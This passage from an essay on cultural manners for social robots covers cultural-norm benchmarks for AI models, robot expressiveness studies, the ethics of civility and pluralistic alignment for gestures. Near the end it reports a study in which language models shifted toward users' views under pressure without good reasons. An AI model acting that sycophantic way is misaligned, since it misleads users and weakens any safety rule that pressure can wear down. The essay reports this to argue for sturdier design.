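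Some of the same researchers have since tested newer models on a wider range of customs. In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,272 pairs of images for 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ only in a culturally important detail. For example, a gift plate in Japan has three fish in one image and four in the other, and "four" sounds like "death" in Japanese. A model has to label each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and scores only if both labels are right. Random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. Scores were lowest for countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

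When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 45.3%, so poor vision explains only part of the failure. Training on 64,000 artificial images raised a small model's average score from 14.9% to 27.7%, but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. A higher average can therefore hide a loss for one country.

*NormViz* covers gifts, meals and rituals as well as gestures, so it can't show whether models have improved on the older gesture test. Google and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. But a designer who asks a model for a "neutral" gesture still has little reason to assume it is neutral outside the United States.

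### Measured and predicted harms

A biased default can lead people to misunderstand the robot. According to Gosetti and Jack, East Asians often recognize the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust significantly less accurately than Westerners do. Recognition also improved when robot expressions were modeled on East Asian viewers, but Bennett's experiments suggest the problem is smaller when people have context.

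The claim that a single standard serves some groups worse is mostly a prediction. Gosetti and Jack expect a robot companion to comfort a sick child less well if its expressions don't match what the child is used to. They also worry about medical students who practice on virtual patients. If the patients all show pain in a Western way, the students may learn to overlook pain in people who show it differently, and then undertreat them. Each step is plausible, but difficulty recognizing facial expressions doesn't establish that care is worse. The closest test so far, the care-home trial, found no significant difference between the matched and generic robots, but it was small enough that it could have missed a moderate one.

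The prediction that a widespread design will put pressure on local customs has the least evidence. Hotel guests in Japan who got used to nodding at robots might bow less to one another, or they might keep separate manners for machines and people. In the greeting experiment in Egypt and Japan, participants answered the human students far more often than the robots, which suggests that many people already make this distinction. Researchers could test the prediction by filming how staff and guests greet each other before a hotel gets robots and a year afterwards, and comparing the change with that in similar hotels without robots.

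### What a standard protects

With a common standard, people can learn a robot's signals once. Someone who learns in Seoul that a robot lowers its arms when it finishes speaking can use that knowledge in Lagos. This matters most to people who find new conventions hard to learn, such as a resident with dementia who moves to a different care home. Makers can also test one set of signals far more thoroughly than forty.

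These benefits depend on manufacturers sharing the standard. If each company uses the same signals everywhere but different ones from its competitors, people have to learn a new set for every brand. A hospital with robots from three makers could then be more confusing than one where all the robots follow local custom.

A standard also helps keep safety signals recognizable. Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) point out in *SafeGesture* that a raised palm can be a greeting or an order to stop. They gave AI models photographs of six hand gestures, combined each with eight settings, such as a factory floor or a hospital ward, and asked what a machine should do. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. It would have scored 58.3% by ignoring the pictures and always giving the most common answer for each setting.

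GPT-4o is an old model, and the answers counted as correct reflect the judgment of the researchers and a few colleagues. But people face the same difficulty when a robot raises its palm at them and they don't know why. A standard can reserve the raised palm for "stop" and forbid robots to use it as a greeting anywhere.

The value of a common warning depends on who is present. Suppose that 99% of local people but only 60% of visitors understand a local warning, while 95% of both groups understand a standard one. If a share v of the people nearby are visitors, the percentage who understand the local warning is

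99 − 39v

The local warning reaches less than 95% of people once visitors make up more than about 10% of those present. In an airport where 30% are visitors, it reaches 87%. In a clinic where 2% are visitors, it reaches 98% and does better on average than the standard warning, but two in five visitors still miss it. Because the signal prevents injuries, that is a strong reason to use the standard warning in the clinic too, perhaps with a spoken warning in the local language.

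A robot with one standard also doesn't need to categorize anyone, whether by a badge or by a camera that estimates ancestry, so it can't offend a guest by guessing her culture wrong. A stateless refugee gets the same greeting as a diplomat. The drawback is that nobody gets the greeting they might have liked best.

Finally, a single standard keeps the robot from posing as a member of the user's culture. A bow or a prayer gesture can suggest that the robot shares a history or a faith with the user, while a plain nod suggests much less. A standard also gives the robot's owner less of the influence that familiar manners seem to bring, although a standard smile can help sell things too.

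### Would people excuse a robot as they excuse a foreigner?

Hosts often forgive a visitor who offers a handshake where people bow. They can tell she comes from elsewhere, and they assume she means well and will learn. If people were as tolerant of robots, default behavior from another culture would do little harm.

The evidence on robots' mistakes is mixed, and it concerns mistakes other than cultural ones. Robohub's *People favour expressive communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) reports a University College London study of a humanoid assistant, BERT2, which suggested that people may trust an expressive and communicative robot more even if it makes mistakes. But users may also lie to such a robot to avoid hurting its feelings, so a guest who smiles at a clumsy greeting may still be bothered by it.

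An experiment on socially expressive robots by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues (*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, July 2026) gives less reason to expect tolerance. Fifty men each talked with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. For half of them, it made eye contact, nodded, gestured and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it spoke the same lines but stayed motionless. The men chatted with the robot, picked survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and it argued for changes to their choices. After two smooth rounds, it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its advice with bad logic.

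When the expressive robot made these errors, activity rose in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this pattern. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social violations and the motionless robot's as mechanical faults. If a wrong greeting works the same way, an expressive robot that offers its hand to someone who doesn't touch strangers may seem rude rather than broken.

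Neither experiment tests whether the robot would seem rude, as a local would, or merely ignorant, as a foreigner would. Researchers could test this by having a robot make the same wrong gesture after introducing it to some people as locally built and to others as newly arrived from abroad, with a human foreigner for comparison. Repetition would also matter. A foreigner who offers her hand every morning for a year to a colleague who always declines it can no longer plead ignorance, and a robot with a fixed standard repeats its mistake in the same way.

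### Lights, sounds and cartoon faces

Designers could give the robot signals that no human uses, the simplest being colored lights, instead of copying one culture's manners. Qureshi and Dautenhahn (2025), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed 15 students videos of a simulated Nao robot that watched someone prepare breakfast. It clapped and lit up green when the person added the right ingredient, and wagged a finger and lit up red for a wrong one. The students found the combined signals helpful, but the lights always came with gestures, so the experiment can't show what the lights contributed.

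Qureshi and Dautenhahn describe an earlier experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten that compared humanlike gestures with colored lights. The gestures significantly affected how people saw the robot, how they felt and what they did. The lights had less effect, though either kind of signal was better than none. A maker that replaces gestures with lights should therefore expect a less engaging robot.

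The meaning of a light's color can also depend on culture. Stock market screens in China, for example, show gains in red and losses in green. Many men in every culture have trouble telling those two colors apart. But people can learn what a light means, as they do with traffic lights, and a robot can signal without relying on color by using a steady light for "waiting" and a flashing one for "about to move".

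Animal-like and cartoon faces can express more. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes how Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip at the University of Glasgow tested five faces and five kinds of sound on Qoobo, a robot cushion with a tail. Twenty-four volunteers wore headsets that overlaid the cushion with the face of an animal, a robot, an emoji or an anime character, or with a bare pair of eyes. The sounds ranged from cat noises to music. Volunteers liked the animal and anime faces best, and faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did.

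The volunteers said it was very important to read the robot's emotions correctly, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They found human sounds easier to read than animal sounds but liked the animal sounds more. A company that chooses a design by popularity alone could end up with one that people misread.

Macdonald concluded that no single face or voice appeals to everyone. Pet owners, for example, were more likely than others to treat the animal-like designs as real pets. Macdonald's experiment did not compare countries. Koda's experiment showed that cartoon faces are not free of culture. Anime also has conventions that people who grew up with Japanese cartoons will know best. Using a cartoon cat avoids the problem of a character posing as Japanese or Egyptian, but people may still disagree about what its face means.

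### Is a restrained face neutral?

The other way to avoid copying one culture is to do less. When a machine doesn't know what a person prefers, it can use a neutral fallback, which is restrained behavior such as a small nod, a slight smile and few gestures. People are then exposed to fewer foreign manners that they could misread.

The experiment with Pepper seems to support restraint, though less strongly than one of the researchers suggests. In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Frank Krueger said, "Expressiveness is not free," but self-reported trust fell sharply with both robots. After the errors began, the robot's influence on people's choices also dropped by more than half. According to Ayaz and colleagues, expressiveness mainly changed how participants' brains handled the errors. Among those who met the expressive robot, people with higher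 levels of the hormone oxytocin during the errors tended to trust it less, and those who trusted it less tended to be less influenced by it. The researchers call these analyses exploratory.

The errors also came in the last part of a two-and-a-half-hour session, so tiredness may have contributed. Additional checks that varied the order gave only weak support for the pattern. All the participants were young men, and the researchers want to repeat the test with women and in other cultures.

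The motionless Pepper did not nod or look at people at all, whereas a polite receptionist does both even when restrained, and participants engaged with it less. The experiment did not include a robot with small movements, which might have kept most of the engagement and avoided some of the wariness, or might have had the drawbacks of both versions.

People also draw conclusions from a still face. In the Finnish–Japanese experiment on gaze, the same nearly motionless face seemed cold to the Japanese students but not to the Finns, which suggests that a blank face is not neutral everywhere. The shape of a face matters too. Gosetti and Jack list larger eyes and upturned mouth corners among the features that can make a face look trustworthy, depending on the culture, so a designer who draws a straight mouth to avoid the question is still making a choice that can affect how people judge the face.

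Limiting a robot's strong expressions therefore works better than banning movement. The robot can avoid broad grins and sweeping gestures but still turn toward a speaker and occasionally look away. It can also say that it is listening, which depends less on how people read its face.

### Who is writing the standard

Engineers have begun to work on common rules. A study group at IEEE, the international engineering association, published *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), a plan for later standards with a chapter on how humanoids interact with people. According to The Robot Report, more than 60 people took part, and their aims include behavior that people can interpret and training for users. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, who led the group, argued that existing standards overlook a robot's emotional influence and its encounters with untrained people. IEEE's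 *Standard Terminology for Human-Robot Interaction*, a project under way since 2021, deals only with definitions.

The most relevant effort is by a working group called HRI4Humanoids. Its survey of experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, aims to develop terminology and technical specifications for seven kinds of social behavior: distance, touch, eye movement, pointing, body movement (including facial expression), sound and timing. Customs differ in most of these, but the survey's opening page, which describes the project and the experts it seeks, doesn't mention culture. It invites experts on interaction between humans, who may well raise the subject. But volunteers who answer a specialist survey in English are unlikely to represent the people who will meet the robots.

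Whether this matters depends on what the group standardizes. A shared vocabulary would do no harm and would help researchers in different countries compare results, since one team may measure distance from a robot's chest and another from its base. A specification that required every humanoid to stop at 120 cm would spread one population's habit around the world. The group could instead specify how to measure distance, set a minimum for physical safety, and require makers to publish their default distance along with the nationalities and ages of the people they tested it on. An engineer who copied that default would then at least know whose comfort it was based on.

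## Whether local manners bind a machine morally

Robot makers may follow local manners because polite robots sell better, but they may also have a moral reason to do so. Where people bow to show respect, a machine that never bows may be treating them disrespectfully. Several philosophers have argued that manners matter morally because people use them to express respect. But they were writing about people, and a robot may have no respect to express.

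### Manners as a way of showing respect

Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argued that respecting people requires directly acknowledging their worth as well as leaving them free to pursue their own goals. In a community where nobody ever violates anyone's rights, a woman might still examine her fingernails whenever you try to talk to her. She hasn't interfered with you, but she implies that your feelings don't matter. Buss concluded that only politeness can acknowledge people's worth directly, and that even telling someone "you are worthy of respect" would just be an odd substitute for "please" and "thank you".

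What counts as polite depends on convention. In an example Buss takes from the philosopher David Hume, a Spanish host walks out of his house before his guest to show that the guest is in charge of it. In other countries, the host shows deference by walking out last. A guest who doesn't know the custom can't appreciate it, and a Spaniard abroad might take offense. Buss concludes that polite people should sometimes break their own code, when the other person is likely to mistake their courtesy for rudeness.

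Cheshire Calhoun's account of civility puts even more weight on how other people will read an action. Love (2017) explains in *Civility* that, for Calhoun, being civil means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness in a "common language" that society recognizes. A man who carefully walks around his neighbor's lawn while sneering about the "precious grass" respects the neighbor's wishes but isn't civil. People can also be uncivil without meaning to be, which makes the account easier to apply to robots, since they may not mean anything by what they do.

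The early Confucians thought that manners also change the people who practice them. According to *Modern Times and Modern Rites*, their word for manners, *li*, covered funerals as well as greetings, posture, tone of voice and rules of deference. In *The Moral Gravity of Mere Trifles*, Olberding explains their view that people learn respect by performing it, much as parents teach children to say "thank you" so that they will come to feel grateful. The Confucian thinker Xunzi added that small signals from others gradually shape how people feel about one another.

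In a modern example, a study of the US Supreme Court found that colleagues and lawyers interrupted each woman justice far more often than each man. Olberding doubts that people can correct such habits by deciding afresh each time. She thinks they do better to adopt a rule against interrupting anyone and follow it until it becomes automatic, which leaves less room for bias.

As far as anyone knows, a robot doesn't come to feel respect by bowing repeatedly, so the Confucian argument about training one's own character doesn't apply to it. But the people around the robot still find its behavior pleasant or grating. A robot can also follow a rule such as "do not interrupt" from its first day, if its makers have written the rule well.

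### From respect to local custom

These accounts suggest an argument for localization:

1. People everywhere deserve respect.
2. People express respect through conventions, which differ from place to place.
3. A gesture expresses respect to someone only if she can recognize it as respectful.
4. Therefore, anyone who ought to show her respect should use the local convention.

Most people agree that everyone deserves respect, but it is less clear that a robot owes it to them. For Buss, treating someone with respect means acknowledging her dignity *because* she has it. A robot that bows because of an entry in a table does not bow for that reason, so the duty must fall on the people who build and use it. *Respectful Things* (2026), which is about smart devices, sets aside whether machines have moral status and assumes only that "machines should treat people like people". A hotel can treat its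 guests this way through things that feel nothing. If a welcome card insults a guest, she blames the hotel, and she can reasonably do the same when its robot insults her.

A convention among people may not extend to machines. A Japanese guest knows what a clerk means by a bow, but the same gesture from a box-shaped robot on wheels may have no settled meaning. Hussain and colleagues' worry that their robot's bow might seem patronizing is partly about this. Makers can't always avoid the problem by leaving manners out, though. Buss points out that almost every meeting calls for something specific, so manners leave little room for neutral behavior. People don't expect an elevator to greet them, but the more a robot resembles a receptionist, the more likely they are to take its silence as a snub.

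The argument is weakest in its last step, which goes from using a gesture that someone can recognize to using the local one. A Brazilian visitor to Osaka may understand a nod better than a formal bow. Buss adds that a person who makes a point of treating a shy stranger with the formality of her own group may be rude, because the formality reminds the stranger that she is an outsider. The argument supports using a sign of respect that the particular person will understand. Local custom is good evidence of what she will understand, but a widely recognized gesture may work just as well.

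Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, distinguishes etiquette, the local rules, from manners, the broader values behind those rules. Different cultures often share these values. A robot could keep the value of attending to the speaker in every culture and vary only the etiquette, such as how often it nods.

The argument also gives makers more reason to avoid local insults than to perform local courtesies. If a robot hands a Ghanaian customer her change with its left hand, she may well recognize the gesture as rude, whereas a robot that nods where people usually bow is only less courteous than it could be. So even a company that uses one standard everywhere has a duty to find out what gives offense where it sells its robots.

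### Respecting custom without relativism

Arguments about localization often confuse three claims. The first is the observation that customs differ. The second is moral relativism, which Wong (2009), in *What Should We Share?*, defines as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments depends on a group's traditions, convictions or practices. The third is that outsiders should defer to local custom, which is itself a moral rule and needs to be defended.

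Different customs don't show that morality is relative. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, but both have the same duty to drive safely. In the same way, localizing a robot's manners needs only a general rule that people should show respect in ways others can recognize, together with facts about what they recognize.

Relativism doesn't support deference either. If morality depends on culture, a manufacturer whose culture believes in treating everyone identically does nothing wrong by its own standards when it ignores Thai custom. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, argues that relativists who insist everyone must tolerate other cultures rely on a universal rule while denying that any exist. Himma (2008), in *The intercultural ethics agenda*, argues that belief in objective moral truth gives people a stronger reason than relativism does to think agreement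 between cultures is worth seeking.

Outsiders have better reasons to defer. A company chooses to bring its robots to a place, while the local people may have had no say. Olberding warns individuals to be very cautious about rejecting a shared practice, since it may hold the wisdom of many generations. Makers' defaults also carry values, and Ess calls the spread of such values through technology "computer-mediated colonization". In one of Ess's examples, Western designers of information systems took openness and equal access for granted, but the Aboriginal Australian communities they dealt with kept some knowledge secret and had rules against speaking the names of the dead.

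None of these reasons is absolute. A company that follows local custom on how deeply its robots bow doesn't have to follow it on everything else.

### One norm, several interpretations

Ess's alternative to relativism is a form of ethical pluralism, in which cultures share a norm but interpret or apply it differently. The idea comes from Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. The meanings differ, but both refer to health. Ess applies this idea to privacy, which Germany and the United States protect mainly as an individual right and China and Thailand protect mainly for families or groups. A bow and a handshake fit the same pattern, since both can express respect.

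No formula can settle whether a practice is an interpretation of a shared norm. Ess relies on *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which people develop through experience and by correcting their mistakes. A robot maker would therefore need advisers who know the culture well, and a way to change the robot's behavior when those advisers turn out to be wrong.

Wong objects that this approach is too loose to rule out relativism. Unless someone specifies what counts as a legitimate shared reference point, people can present contradictory practices as interpretations of the same norm. Wong also considers fixing a norm's meaning and letting each culture justify it in its own way. Some Buddhists, for example, defend privacy as protection against human greed rather than as an individual right. But a single culture can contain traditions that support a norm and others that reject it,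 so this doesn't guarantee agreement either.

Ess replies that people can misuse any ethical doctrine, and that practical wisdom includes learning from errors of judgment. Ess also accepts that people must sometimes take a stand, and treats pluralism as one ethical tool among several. Ess thereby concedes much of Wong's point, because pluralism alone isn't enough to determine when to take a stand.

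The concession makes little difference for most greetings. A nod, a bow and a handshake are all acceptable if a guest can reasonably read each as an acknowledgment of her worth. Wong's objection matters much more when a custom ranks people, because the custom's defenders can call its treatment of those ranked lower another interpretation of respect.

### Customs that rank people

A robot that faithfully copies a country's manners will also copy how those manners rank people, but unequal treatment isn't always disrespectful. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) examined role-based ethics, in which what people owe each other depends on their roles, as a basis for designing robots. Buss likewise thinks students may defer to teachers more than teachers defer to them, so long as each can still show the other respect.

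By contrast, Buss counts a code as bad manners if it tells some people to treat others as worthless. The main example is the code under which Brahmins, at the top of India's caste system, humiliated the people they considered untouchable. Those people had to call their own children something like "calves" and, when speaking to a Brahmin, call themselves something like "your humble dog". Buss judges a code by whether it lets everyone acknowledge everyone else's dignity.

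A robot can follow the Japanese custom of bowing without ranking the people it greets. A robot that followed the custom exactly, and could tell a manager from a cleaner, might bow at 30 degrees to the manager and 15 degrees to the cleaner. But the depth of a bow depends on the two people's relative rank, and a robot has no rank. Its makers can therefore have it treat every guest as a senior and bow equally to both. The manager may want to be distinguished from the cleaner, but an equal bow insults neither of them.

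Whether a robot should avert its gaze from women is harder to judge. In some communities men lower their eyes around women they aren't related to, and a woman there may find a robot's steady gaze intrusive. But if she asks a pharmacy robot about her own medicine and it looks at her husband while it answers, it treats him as the customer. The robot could instead lower its gaze, keep its body turned toward her and wait for her reply. If it lowered its gaze for everyone in that community, it wouldn't have to guess anyone's sex.

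The distance a robot keeps can also protect people or degrade them. A woman may want a robot that looks male to stay farther away, and keeping that distance serves her. But a robot that kept farther away from Dalits, who were once called untouchable, would repeat the claim that they are impure. Makers should not offer that setting, no matter who asks for it.

The argument for following customs of rank is that local people understand them in ways outsiders often don't. A designer who sees only submission in a lowered gaze may misread what it means to the people involved. A robot that breaks the custom may also embarrass the person it was meant to help, who has to keep living among her neighbors.

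Part of the argument for refusing is that a robot maker can repeat a degrading custom in thousands of places at once. Wen, Kim and colleagues warn that robots may have "ripple effects" on how people behave toward one another. A child who sees the household robot serve his father and brothers first every evening may come to believe that they should be served first. No experiment described here has tested whether robots reinforce customs of rank, but the custom insults the person served last even if it has no later effect.

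Critics of refusal object that it imposes the designer's morality. If a company in California won't let its robots serve men first where people expect it, the company is replacing their judgment with its own. Defenders of refusal can reply that members of a culture disagree too. In Kuwait, a taboo discouraged young men and women from talking to each other without a chaperone, but Ess describes research by Deborah Wheeler, who found that they talked extensively in online chatrooms, which sometimes led to marriage. India's own constitution abolished untouchability in 1950. A maker that adopts "the local custom" may therefore be siding with the people who have the most authority to define it.

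This reply shows only that following the custom is no more neutral than refusing it, not that the designer is right. A company that refuses still needs a moral reason, and such reasons are sometimes open to dispute. Buss notes that reasonable people disagree about a code that requires only men to hold doors open for women. Some think it implies that women are inferior. Others think it can express genuine respect, even though it reflects and reinforces an unjust society.

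Letting people choose is often better than having the robot follow or refuse a local custom, provided the right person chooses. People should be able to decide how a robot treats them but not how it treats others. A woman could ask the robot to lower its gaze when it speaks to her, but her husband couldn't ask on her behalf. A manager could request a deeper bow for himself but not a shallower one for his staff. A choice made in front of others may not be free, so people should be able to set their preferences privately, perhaps on their phones. The makers must still choose a default for anyone who doesn't set a preference.

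Makers can also replace an objectionable custom with another sign of respect. Love imagines a woman called Mina, whose country expects guests to offer a blessing in the dictator's name when they enter a home. Mina can't do this in good conscience, so she bows to her hosts and thanks them instead. Calhoun's account seems to imply that she has failed to show respect. Love objects that Mina should be able to explain what she meant. Since a robot has no conscience, its makers can explain their own moral reasons for changing the custom. Where custom puts men first, for example, their robot could greet the whole group warmly and then serve people in the order they arrived.

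### Whether a polite machine deceives

Olberding recounts that the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau complained of the "uniform and deceitful veil of civility". A robot's manners may seem even more deceptive, since there may be no feeling behind them. When it bows to a guest, she may think it respects her or belongs to her culture.

But people don't usually promise a feeling by being polite. A tired clerk who wishes a guest good morning isn't lying, because everyone knows the words are customary. Buss grants that manners are about appearances but argues that appearing to respect people is an essential part of respecting them. The clerk becomes a hypocrite only if he is charming while he cheats the guest. Likewise, if a robot bows and then steers guests toward overpriced rooms, the hotel that owns it is using the bow to deceive them. A sign saying "I am a machine" wouldn't cure this, because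 the guests would still be mistaken about the hotel's intentions.

A bow alone doesn't imply that a robot belongs to a culture, since foreigners bow in Japan without pretending to be Japanese. A local accent, a local name and stories about a childhood in Osaka suggest more strongly that it does. The stories are false, so designers should leave them out rather than add a disclaimer.

False impressions of feeling are harder to correct. *Respectful Things* cites research in which people rated a machine more politely when it asked for the rating itself than when a person or an identical machine asked. They presumably knew it was a machine and were polite anyway. So telling people the truth about a robot may correct what they believe without changing how they respond to it. A resident with dementia may also forget what she was told. The robot can still greet her warmly, but it shouldn't say that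 it missed her.

Disclosure is more useful when it covers how the robot chose its manners. A hotel whose robot bows to everyone could state this on a small sign. If the robot picks greetings by nationality, as the badge-reading robot does, the hotel could explain this on a screen and let guests choose a different greeting. Guests can't object to the robot looking up their nationality if they don't know that it did.

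## Extending pluralistic alignment to movement and expression

Even if robot makers accept that everyone deserves a greeting they can recognize as respectful, they may not know which movement to program. Researchers on pluralistic alignment have studied a similar problem with chatbots, whose users disagree about politics, religion and much else. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that the usual training fits a model to people's average preference and treats their disagreements as noise. They proposed three alternatives: a model can offer the range of reasonable responses, follow an outlook that someone chooses for it, or match the spread of opinion in a population. They were writing about language models, but they defined these alternatives broadly enough to cover other kinds of output, including greetings.

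### Three forms of pluralism in one body

A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. For example, a chatbot asked how to greet a stranger can describe the bow, the nod and the handshake, and where each is common.

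A robot can't bow, nod and shake hands all at once, and it would look ridiculous doing them in turn. A screen, though, can show several options together. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users several AI personas side by side, each with its own perspective. A hospital kiosk could likewise show three characters with different manners and let the visitor pick one. A robot with one body has to look for a greeting that suits everyone. If one visitor would accept a bow or a nod and another would accept a nod or a handshake, only the nod suits both.

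The definition of "reasonable" also needs an extra condition for gestures. Plenty of people consider a thumbs-up friendly, so it would meet the current definition even though it insults others. A person also can't skip a gesture a robot makes in front of her the way she can skip a paragraph she dislikes in a chatbot's answer.

A steerable model answers a question in a way that fits a given attribute, such as a culture or a value. The conference robot that looks up a greeting by nationality is a simple example. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. A robot that asks a visitor how she wants to be greeted avoids this, because she chooses the attribute herself.

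Researchers disagree about whether following one person's wishes counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steering. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat it as a neighboring field, because predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. This distinction matters to robot makers because a robot could please everyone who states a preference and still serve badly the people who never state one.

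Steering by culture may also make cultures look more alike than they are. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, had 18 language models answer 223 questions about values as if they came from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. On a scale from 0 to 100, the real countries differed by an average of 44, while the most varied model's answers differed by 36. The study represented each real country by its most common answer to each question, so the comparison leaves out people who answered differently. Similarly, a robot that bows to every Japanese visitor makes no allowance for those who prefer another greeting.

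A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would. If 70% of people prefer a bow, such a robot bows in 70% of its greetings.

### What happens to the other 30%

Suppose that 70% of a hospital's visitors prefer a bow and 30% prefer a nod. If the robot picks at random in those proportions, the chance that a visitor gets the greeting she prefers is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

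A robot that always bows suits 70% of visitors. Random matching can't do better, because its result is a weighted average of 70% and 30%. Asking visitors what they prefer could suit nearly everyone. If 90% answer and the robot bows to the rest, it suits 97%.

The table separates the two groups because the overall figures don't show who gets the wrong greeting. It assumes that people in both groups are equally likely to answer the question.

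| The robot's rule | Suits people who prefer a bow | Suits people who prefer a nod | Suits visitors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bow | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Bow at random 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ask, and bow if there is no answer | 100% | 90% | 97% |

A robot that always bows would give 156 unwanted bows a year to a patient who prefers a nod and comes for dialysis three times a week. With random matching she would get a nod on about 47 of those visits, but patients who prefer a bow would sometimes get a nod too. If the hospital judges a rule only by how well it serves the worst-served group, choosing between the two greetings by coin toss is the best rule that doesn't involve asking patients. But a patient who gets a bow on Monday and a nod on Wednesday may wonder what she has done wrong. Sorensen and colleagues themselves consider randomness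 unsuitable where a model's behavior needs tight control.

A hospital with ten robots could avoid the randomness by having seven that always bow and three that always nod. This would match the population too, but it would help visitors only if they could tell the robots apart and choose which one to approach.

The calculation so far treats every mismatch as equally bad. Suppose instead that a nod causes one unit of annoyance to people who prefer a bow, while a bow causes three units to people who prefer a nod. Always bowing then causes an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units per visitor, and always nodding causes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The robot should nod to everyone, even though most visitors prefer a bow. By the same reasoning, the best greeting for strangers could be one that nobody prefers, if nearly everyone tolerates it.

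A robot can match a population's overall preferences exactly and still treat both halves of it badly. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with an invented example, which also works for greetings. Half the visitors are old and half are young, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young prefer a bow. A robot that reverses these rates bows to 20% of the old and 80% of the young. It bows half the time, which matches the visitors' overall preference, but it gives people the greeting they prefer only 32% of the time, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin.

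### When several people are watching

When the robot gestures to one person in a hospital lobby, everyone there can see it. A thumbs-up that a child asks for may insult a man waiting behind her. Steering can determine what the robot should do for the child, but not how to weigh her wishes against his. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) connects such conflicts to social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's differing preferences into one decision.

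Suppose nine people arrive together and the robot has to greet them all with one gesture.

| Number of visitors | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bow | Nod | Handshake |
| 3 | Handshake | Nod | Bow |
| 2 | Nod | Handshake | Bow |

If the robot counts only first choices, the bow wins with four votes, although five of the nine people like it least. If it compares the gestures in pairs, the nod wins, beating the bow by five to four and the handshake by six to three, even though only two people would choose it first. Approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, would probably favor the nod too.

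Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Pairwise comparison, for instance, can produce a cycle in which majorities prefer the bow to the nod, the nod to the handshake, and the handshake to the bow. Such a cycle is a serious problem in politics, but a robot can respond to it by saying hello without a gesture.

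A more practical weakness is that rankings don't show how strongly people feel. One of the nine may have a religious objection to touching strangers, while the others find a handshake a bit stiff. Before counting preferences, the robot's makers should therefore rule out gestures that would seriously offend someone. Ratto and colleagues similarly argue that safety and rights should limit which preferences a pluralistic system acts on. These limits have to apply to vetoes too, so that a visitor can't stop the robot from greeting people he looks down on.

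A robot can't ask everyone in a lobby what they prefer, and it shouldn't guess people's customs from their faces, so local people have to make most of the choices in advance. At the desk, the robot can limit how many people see a disputed gesture, for example by showing the child's thumbs-up on a small screen in front of her.

### Scoping, signalling and repair

A system can treat different people differently and still handle each encounter badly. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue this in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* about chatbots that agree with whoever is typing. Such a chatbot expresses many views across its users, but each user hears only their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to do three further things within a conversation, which they call scoping, signalling and repair.

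Scoping means marking a view as one among several. A robot can't do this well with its body, because no gesture means "I know that other people greet each other differently". But it can avoid confidently displaying one group's custom, and its screen can show the message "I nod to everyone. Tap here to change this."

Signalling means openly acknowledging a conflict. If a patient asks the robot to come closer than its safety limit allows, it should explain why it is staying where it is, or she may think it is avoiding her. Conflicts between people are more delicate. If two visitors at the desk have asked for different distances, the robot should keep to the larger one without announcing that someone has asked for more room, because the other person will know who. The robot only needs to say, "I'll stay here and speak up."

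Repair means changing position for a good reason and not because of pressure. For manners, this standard needs adjusting because a visitor who says "please don't bow to me" doesn't have to give a reason. The robot should stop, say "of course" and, if she agrees, remember her wish. The distinction between reasons and pressure matters for rules that protect people, because a visitor who demands five times that the robot turn off its warning light hasn't given it a better reason by repeating the demand.

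A robot that runs on a language model may handle such pressure poorly. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on disputed value questions and found that both tended to move toward the user's view without giving good reasons. The test was small and used only text, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Even so, makers would be wise to keep safety signals in separate software that no conversation can alter.

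### What developers have written down

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the Spec's five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms and attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For a robot in a lobby, those affected would include onlookers.

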